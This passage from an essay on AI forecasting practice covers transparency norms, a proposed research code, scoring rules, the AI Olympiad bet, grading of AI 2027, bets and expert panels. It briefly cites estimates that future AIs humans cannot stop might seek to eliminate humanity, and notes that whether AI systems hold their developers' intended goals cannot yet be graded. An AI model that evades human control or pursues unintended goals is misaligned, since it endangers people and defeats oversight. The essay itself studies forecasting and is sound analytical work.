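Meeting the highest standard takes a lot of work. Muehlhauser describes a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell that has 125 endnotes, and says most analysts shouldn't attempt anything similar. The funder Open Philanthropy likewise decided, in *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, that explaining nearly everything suited GiveWell, which exists to advise the public, but didn't suit its own work. This decision probably made it harder for outsiders to settle the later dispute about what the funder had believed.

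The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that demands for transparency push people to hide their real reasons and invent others for the public. A forecaster whose date rests mostly on intuition might build an impressive model to justify it. Muehlhauser's approach reduces this danger by letting people say they are relying on intuition.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions*, which he wrote after someone misinterpreted his views, meets most of these norms. He gives his dates, names the people he defers to, presents arguments for an earlier and a later arrival of AGI, and admits that one figure is a "hand-wavey attempt" to combine others. He also distinguishes his median date for AGI, 2034, from his most likely scenario, in which AGI arrives in 2031.

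Alexander handles risk in the same way. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can't stop will want to eliminate humanity, assuming companies keep working on safety as much as they do now. If they did only what ordinary business incentives encourage, he would say 50%. If humanity isn't eliminated, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails its potential, such as a dictatorship or a nuclear war on the way. His chance of some lasting disaster is therefore about 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%. A list of famous p(doom)s could print 20%, 44% or 50% beside his name. The drawback is that few people will read a long essay to find out what one blogger expects.

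### A code for safety research

In July 2026 an academic at Lancaster University proposed making such habits compulsory. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, sets out a code called ECAISA, with eight principles. Navaie wrote it for claims that an AI system or method is safe. The right-hand column below applies it to forecasts:

| Principle | What researchers must do | What it could mean for a forecast |
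|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Register plans in advance and release code and data | Publish the model and its settings |
| Full reporting | Report failures, funding, conflicts of interest and privileged access | Say who pays the forecaster and what inside information they have seen |
| Claims in proportion to evidence | Match the strength of a claim to measured support | Give a range as wide as the evidence warrants |
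| Independent verification | Have outsiders try to break any major claim | Let critics rerun the model |
| Care of materials | Keep permanent, numbered versions | Keep old forecasts online |
| Organised scepticism | Publish hostile reviews and reward people who find flaws | Pay critics who find mistakes |
| Accounting for uncertainty | Keep an updated list of assumptions, unknowns and ways to be wrong | List what would make the date too early or too late |
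| Epistemic hygiene | Label conjecture, and say what a claim implies and what would change it | Mark guesses as guesses, and name the evidence that would move them |

The requirements rise with the stakes. Exploratory work needs only clearly labelled conjectures, a list of uncertainties and a statement of conflicts of interest. A claim used to justify releasing an AI system or making a government decision needs to meet all eight principles. The same forecast can move from the lowest level to the highest when it is put to a different use. A researcher's guess on a forum that AGI will arrive in 2028 is exploratory, but it needs to meet all eight principles if a company includes it in advice to the White House.

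The code also covers evidence that is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. Researchers can release everything, release a redacted version and record why, show the sensitive parts only to vetted outsiders, or announce what they are withholding and publish it later. A committee decides, and it must normally include an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. Its members sign a public record that gives a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. Anyone can challenge a restriction, which then goes to a committee with at least half its members new to the case.

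This would suit forecasters who expect AGI soon for reasons that might help a company build it. They could say that they have such reasons and show them to a few critics. METR's report on Anthropic followed part of this approach, but Anthropic decided what to redact. Under Navaie's code, named outsiders would have shared responsibility for each restriction, and readers would have known when to expect a review.

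No one appears to have adopted the code yet. Navaie acknowledges that a company adopting it alone would take on documentation and hostile review that its rivals avoid, and so proposes that journals, funders and regulators require it. Current practice falls far short of the code. Navaie scored eight influential papers on making AI behave as intended, and all of them got zero for structured accounting of uncertainty and for full reporting. In a separate pilot of ten papers, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. Both samples are small and contain no timeline forecasts, and Navaie mostly scored them alone. Navaie calls the code a well-specified proposal that has not been validated.

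### Quoting fewer numbers

Some people would deal with bad numbers by using fewer of them. The LessWrong contributor who called p(doom) a shibboleth wants people worried about AI to drop the term. The contributor argues that listeners don't know which disaster it covers, that explicit probabilities sound strange to most people, and that opponents dismiss them as made up. Campaigners warned about climate change and nuclear war mostly without explicit probabilities. The contributor would describe a specific outcome to people who understand probability, and tell everyone else something like "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

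One reader argued that a single p(doom) leaves out what people do in response, so it makes the risk of extinction look fixed and encourages fatalism. That is a good criticism of the usual number, and the remedy is to give two probabilities, one with strong regulation and one without.

Other readers disagreed about whether stating a number helps persuade people. One recalled that many people had rejected earlier arguments about the far future because those arguments multiplied tiny probabilities by enormous stakes, and that saying the risk wasn't tiny had answered that objection. Another replied that nobody can check a p(doom) against past cases, and that explaining how a particular development raises the danger is more convincing.

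Decisions are harder to make without numbers. Suppose a safety measure is worth taking only if the risk is above 5%. Two advisers both call the risk "serious", but one means 2% and the other 40%. They disagree about whether to take the measure, but this may not come out until someone asks for a figure. Muehlhauser similarly argues for using probabilities when a claim matters enough, because readers interpret words such as "plausible" differently. This is compatible with the contributor's advice about public speaking, since a campaigner can leave the number out of a speech and still give it to anyone who asks.

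The head of PauseAI US made a different complaint, about timelines. The campaigner thought the danger had been too high and too close for at least two years. A pause makes sense on this view whether AGI is near or some way off, so a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile. The campaigner had seen people abandon projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. Constant talk of dates also frightens newcomers without telling them what to do.

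One reader agreed that people plan too much around a median year, but thought better forecasts would still improve important decisions. Most people in government don't yet expect dramatic changes from AI, and forecasts based on evidence had already caught the attention of some of them. The campaigner answered that dates cause panic and lead people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence, but accepted that careful work such as *AI 2027* can help with outreach.

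The campaigner's advice works for choices that would be the same whichever plausible date turned out to be right, but people need at least a rough probability distribution over dates to know which choices those are. For example, starting a five-year doctorate may be sensible for someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before they finish, and a mistake for someone who gives it 60%.

### A vague statement, rewritten

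Anthropic's March 2025 statement, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", lacks a probability and a testable milestone. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, also noted that this official view needn't be that of most of Anthropic's employees. A version that follows the norms might read as follows. It borrows Greenblatt's definition of powerful AI. Only Anthropic could supply the real probabilities and reasons, so those below are invented:

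> As of March 2025, we think there is a 50% chance that by the end of June 2027 AI will be able to do virtually all AI research without human help, and the great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. We give this a 10% chance by mid-2026, an 80% chance by the end of 2032, and a 5% chance of never happening. These figures assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. This is mainly our chief executive's estimate, which he based on trends in test scores, internal results that we can show only to vetted outsiders, and a good deal of intuition. We have not built a formal model. The staff who wrote this document would have given a median of 2030 from their own reading of the evidence. We sell AI, and investors may value us more highly if they expect AI this capable soon. If AI isn't making our engineers at least twice as fast by mid-2026, we will move our median to 2028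 or later.

The original sentence has 13 words and fits in a headline, while the corrected version takes three paragraphs. A spokesperson could shorten the corrected version to "an even chance by mid-2027, but a one in five chance that it takes until after 2032", which keeps the most important correction.

The second paragraph would probably be the hardest for a company to publish, because it reveals a disagreement among staff and a financial interest. It would also give critics more to attack than a vague sentence does. Greenblatt thought Anthropic deserved some credit for making a prediction at all. If critics withhold that credit and treat precise forecasts more harshly than vague ones, companies will have good reason to say only that powerful AI "could" come soon.

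## Norms for scoring forecasts and recording revisions

Forecasters who state an estimate clearly still have little reason to be accurate if nobody checks the result. Attempts to reward accuracy over consistency include scoring formulas, public grading, bets and dated records of every revision. The mathematics of scoring is well established, and the best evidence on who forecasts well comes from geopolitical forecasting tournaments. There are only a few public records for AI forecasts, and most cover a year or two.

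### Two scoring rules

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The *logarithmic score*, written as a penalty, is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in bits. A forecast of 50% always scores one bit.

Both rules are *proper*, meaning that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 30% chance. If they state a probability q, their expected Brier score is 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q², which equals 0.21 + (q − 0.3)², so any departure from 30% makes it worse. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, its expected value would be 0.3 + 0.4q, and the forecaster would do best by stating 0%. Even a proper rule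 encourages honest forecasts only when forecasters care about their own score rather than their rank, so a prize for the single best forecaster tempts them to exaggerate.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when someone is confidently wrong. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who gave it 0.01% gets 0.9998, which is hardly worse. Their logarithmic penalties are 6.6 and 13.3 bits. The logarithmic score is therefore better at separating people who give very small probabilities, as many sceptics do for AI catastrophe.

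### Scoring the Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad is one of the few about AI with two named sides, two probabilities and a clear end. They argued in November 2021, and in February 2022 Christiano set out the terms of their bet, which staked credibility rather than money, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the 2022–2025 contests would reach gold in it under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. Christiano invited him to name a higher number, which would have earned Yudkowsky more credit if he turned out to be right, and then treated his forecast as exactly 16%.

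| Forecast | Brier score if AI wins gold | Log penalty if AI wins gold | Brier score if not | Log penalty if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 8% | 0.846 | 3.64 bits | 0.006 | 0.12 bits |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 0.706 | 2.64 bits | 0.026 | 0.25 bits |
| A guess of 50% | 0.250 | 1.00 bit | 0.250 | 1.00 bit |

Yudkowsky beat Christiano by exactly one bit because he had given twice the probability to an AI winning gold. Both scored worse than a 50% guess would have. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, at 2.3%, did worse still, with a penalty of 5.4 bits. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have beaten Yudkowsky by about an eighth of a bit.

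Before the July 2025 contest, Christiano went to a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, and posted his conditions for conceding. The AI had to exist before the problems came out, work within 4.5 hours on each of the two days, and earn gold from fully correct answers alone. A company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one, but he would accept its own grading if that looked defensible. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had once spoken of the ability existing "by the end of 2025", which is a looser condition. If AI could attempt the 2025 problems until December, Christiano would have put the probability at about 10%.

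In the same comment, he wrote that a desire for consistency had helped push his estimate down. He had begun the argument with a much more extreme view, and raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He didn't think the desire for consistency was the main reason his estimate was low, since AI's progress in mathematics had been close to the fastest he'd thought plausible.

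OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), both scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Olympiad graders marked DeepMind's answers and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. A comment under Christiano's original post records that the market resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation. He had also given a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither system solved it. Yudkowsky had offered no number for that, so their forecasts can't be compared on that question.

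Other people trading on the same event faced different rules. One market, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, would pay out only if one of two outside prize competitions showed that an AI had won. In its last recorded trades, "yes" cost a tenth of a cent, although Christiano had good grounds to concede. Yudkowsky had foreseen this kind of problem in 2021, when he complained that a rule like the one in the IMO Grand Challenge, one of the two competitions, that the AI be open source could make a prediction fail even if the ability existed.

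The result was also weaker evidence about AI than it looked. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the 2025 exam was unusually lopsided, with five easy or medium problems and one that was extremely hard. AI systems could already solve problems like the five easier ones, so the medal mostly showed that they had become more reliable. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* took the result more seriously, because general-purpose language models had achieved it without tools. The bet didn't specify a method, so its score is the same under either interpretation.

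When a commenter suggested that readers increase their trust in Yudkowsky relative to Christiano by about 5%, Christiano agreed that doubling it was unreasonable as general advice, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had studied the question carefully.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened. For each measure, they estimated the pace of progress relative to the scenario, where 100% means as fast as predicted and 50% means half as fast. Their overall figure was about 65%. In July they added a note that newer data put it at about 75%.

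The overall figure combines very different results. In the scenario, AI's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

The result depends a good deal on how the predictions are averaged. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo first combined the predictions within each category, so that computing power counted as one category among several, and got 58–66%.

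A forecast's score can depend on whether graders average over predictions or over categories. Suppose seven predictions about computing power come in at 100% of the expected pace, and eight others, spread over three categories, come in at 50%. The mean of all 15 predictions is 73%, but the mean of the four categories is 62.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories because they were mostly unsure what AI could do with a given amount of computing power, rather than how much companies would have. Their reason is sensible, and their choice gave the less flattering figure. Graders don't have to defend their method afterwards if they choose it before seeing the results.

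A forecast's score also depends on what the results are compared with. AI's time horizon on software tasks grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the AI Futures Project's 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace on the mistaken graph that titotal had criticised. On how much AI speeds up research, progress looked far behind the scenario partly because the graders had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The AI Futures Project explained that its original estimate was too high because it had published *AI 2027* before METR found that AI slowed some programmers down.

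By August, Lifland and colleagues put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. They had removed older predictions, including those about mid-2025 benchmarks, so the rise from 65% isn't due only to faster progress. In their timelines, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

The AI 2027 team also judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace, though it was grading its own work. It did record misses, such as the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which the scenario put at three to nine months and the team estimated at no more than two. By August 2026 the team also saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which happens by then in the scenario. A larger gap, noticed by a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, is that nobody can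 yet grade the claims about whether AI systems have the goals their developers intended, although anyone can check a revenue figure.

Counts of hits and misses are hard to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, graded 69 of its own forecasts and found 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. That is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. Without a probability for each forecast, readers can't tell whether 48% is good, because a forecaster can get close to 100% by predicting only near-certainties.

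### What forecasters expected of 2025

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would change by the end of 2025. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The starting scores below include OpenAI's o3 model where the survey's organisers updated them:

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
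|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; about 1 matches a human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
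| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts for two benchmarks were almost exact, and only Cybench was far off. The forecasters did worse on AI's effects in the world. They overestimated public concern and, although they expected unusually fast AI progress, predicted only about half of AI companies' actual revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure for revenue, but this doesn't explain the whole error. Even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion, which is still too low.

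The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of several dangers. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for AI acting on its own. All three ratings rose. The medians' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from guessing 50% each time, though three related questions are too few to judge anyone's skill. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework in April 2025. Any question that relies on a company's own ratings can become impossible to score in this way.

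Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her answers had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

### Bets

People who bet have to agree on what would prove each of them wrong, and whoever is wrong loses something. But a bet reveals less about their beliefs than a stated probability does. A bet at odds of 9 to 1 against shows only that one person thinks the chance is above 10% and the other thinks it is below. Someone may also be willing to lose a small stake for the publicity.

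Some AI bets have ended with a clear concession. In 2022, Matthew Barnett offered to bet against rapid progress on a list of AI milestones. He conceded in March 2023, years before the deadline, in a post called *Conceding a short timelines bet early*. He expected to lose, and thought any win would probably be on a technicality. An early concession is more useful to other people than a payment on the final day, because they can use the information sooner.

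Winning a bet doesn't necessarily persuade anyone else. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, someone who had made a similar bet with Michael Vassar, with Zvi to settle any dispute, asked readers how to use a win to change other people's minds.

Someone who bets on extinction can't collect if they win, so the sceptic usually pays first. In 2017 Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by the start of 2030. For someone sure the world will survive, this is a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Many people would borrow on those terms without worrying about AI, so agreeing to the bet is weak evidence of a person's p(doom).

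The terms of a bet also have to suit both sides. A reader of Cotra's review offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but noted that the reader could invest the money instead and Cotra could take out a loan. The sceptic, who pays up front, will want a better return than the stock market gives, and the worried person will want a cheaper loan than a bank offers. There may be no rate that satisfies both, however much they disagree about AI. The sceptic also needs to trust that someone who expects the world to end will keep enough money to repay.

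Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into the same problem when they discussed a bet on whether the world economy would double within four years before any AI catastrophe. Christiano suggested paying Yudkowsky once the end looked close enough to rule out four more years of growth, for example if the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He admitted that paying someone just before the end was unsatisfying. Their Olympiad bet avoided the problem because it would be settled well before any catastrophe, but that also meant it tested much less of what they disagreed about.

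### Recording a change of mind

Forecasts can be graded and bets settled once the outcome is known. Until then, readers can only judge how someone revises, which requires seeing the old estimates as well as the new one. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues listed a reason for each change to their dates and linked to their previous forecasts. In August they also disclosed a change in the question they were forecasting, which readers might otherwise have mistaken for a change in their views. Their supporting documents had implied that the dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, but some of the forecasters had been assuming no such slowdown. From then on, all their dates assumed none.

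The group also tries to publish updates every quarter. It began its August update, which was late, by reporting that its timelines had barely changed. When forecasters publish only after a large change in their views, readers can't tell whether silence means they still hold the old view or have stopped checking. A schedule may also make revising less embarrassing, because readers expect some change each time, though nobody seems to have tested this on AI forecasters.

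Better evidence links frequent revision with accuracy. In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes, while less skilled ones tended to re-enter their old number or make rare, large revisions. Frequent updaters also looked up more information, so someone who changes a number every week without learning anything shouldn't expect the same benefit. Most of the tournament's questions were resolved within months, with a steady supply of news. When much of the new evidence about AI arrives at once, as it did with METR's report on Anthropic, a large revision can be right.

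Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds. In his 2022 post, Christiano wrote that an Olympiad gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He gave gold an 8% chance, so four contests without one should have lowered that probability to about 23.7% (0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 23.7% ≈ 25%). Such statements let readers check whether forecasters revise their views as they said they would, and whether the planned revisions are consistent with each other.

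Critics who grade other people's forecasts can also state what evidence would change their verdicts. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assesses Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 essay, which predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade. It also names the evidence that would reverse each verdict, so a reader who suspects the grader of bias can hold the grader to those conditions later.

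Psychologists have tried to make it more normal to admit doubt publicly. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021), by Julia Rohrer and colleagues, describes the Loss-of-Confidence Project, for which researchers wrote 13 statements explaining why they no longer trusted one of their own published findings. In a survey for the same project, 44% of the scientists who replied had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but fewer than a fifth of those had made their doubts public. The respondents chose to take part, so the true share could be quite different. The gap suggests that many people change their minds without telling those who still rely on the old claim.

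An AI forecaster could write such a statement about a model or an argument as well as a date. Alexander Wei of OpenAI came close to doing this when he announced the company's Olympiad result. He recalled that in 2021 he had predicted AI would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and had thought everyone else was too optimistic. His error was unusually easy to admit because his own team had just helped to prove him wrong.

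### Asking the same people again

Asking a standing panel the same question again can show how views change within the same pool of people, including the views of members who would never write a post about changing their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. In the eighth wave, in spring 2026, the institute repeated a question from the first wave for the first time.

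The panel has also shown how much the meaning of a forecast depends on the question's wording. One question in the first wave described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each description as the best match. The average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid", and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

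A predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 70% chance that 80% of the panel will choose "slow", and a 30% chance that only 10% will. The expected share for "slow" is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% = 59%, but the panellist sees a 70% chance that most of the panel will choose it. After titotal and other critics complained, the institute reworded both its report and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, to give the result as an expected share of panellists.

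Critics also objected that even "slow", the lowest option, described a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. One of the researchers replied that panellists only had to pick the closest match, so "slow" covered anything slower, and that some people thought AI had already reached that level. Picking the closest match lets every panellist answer, but a vote for "slow" could come from someone who expects AI to take over much routine office work or from someone who expects it to stall.

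Short summaries can also lose important nuance. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complained that the institute's blog post about a later wave oversimplified the full report's findings on when AI would beat superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but readers can compare the post with the report.

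### Near-term scores and distant dates

Telling two similar forecasters apart by their scores takes many questions, and AGI will arrive at most once. If a series of unrelated events each has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% every time will have a Brier score only 0.01 lower (better), on average, than one who says 60%. Luck changes that gap by about 0.09 on any one question, so it would take about 340 questions for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error.

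A single deadline also treats a near miss like a distant one. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025. The verdict would be the same whether AI solved one a few months later or never did. Asking for a probability at several dates gives a fairer picture. In this invented comparison, two people forecast a milestone that AI reaches during 2026:

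| | By end of 2025 | By end of 2026 | By end of 2027 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 60% | 75% | 85% | 0.15 |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3% | 6% | 0.61 |
| What happened | No | Yes | Yes | – |

The sceptic scores much better on the 2025 question alone, but the optimist does much better across all three dates. The *continuous ranked probability score* is the version of this scoring method that covers every possible date.

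Prediction markets also work poorly for distant dates. Suppose a market gives a 10% chance to something that everyone considers impossible, and the question closes in ten years. A trader who buys "no" for 90 cents collects a dollar at the end, a return of only about 1.1% a year. Unless the market pays interest, traders will put their money elsewhere and leave the price wrong. One trader on the Olympiad market pushed its price down from 58% to 40%, then complained about having money tied up for years.

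Accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu used two seasons of a geopolitical tournament to study how to identify such forecasters from past results and from tests taken beforehand. This consistency supports giving more weight to people with strong records, at least on questions like those they have already answered. It doesn't show that someone who predicts next year's elections or benchmarks well can also predict AI in 2045.

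In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, people who expected AI to outperform humans at everything by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that two forecasters can agree on how quickly benchmark scores will rise but disagree about what the scores mean. Disagreement about what scores mean is an important difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI much later. More benchmark questions won't settle such a disagreement. Forecasts of how much paid work AI takes over, or how much faster companies do research, would test it sooner.

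The same difficulty affects estimates of risk. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP, reports panellists' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity, and their forecasts of smaller harms, such as financial losses from cybercrime. Researchers will be able to score the forecasts of smaller harms within a few years, but a panellist who predicts cybercrime perfectly could still misjudge the risk of catastrophe, which may depend on abilities that no AI yet has.
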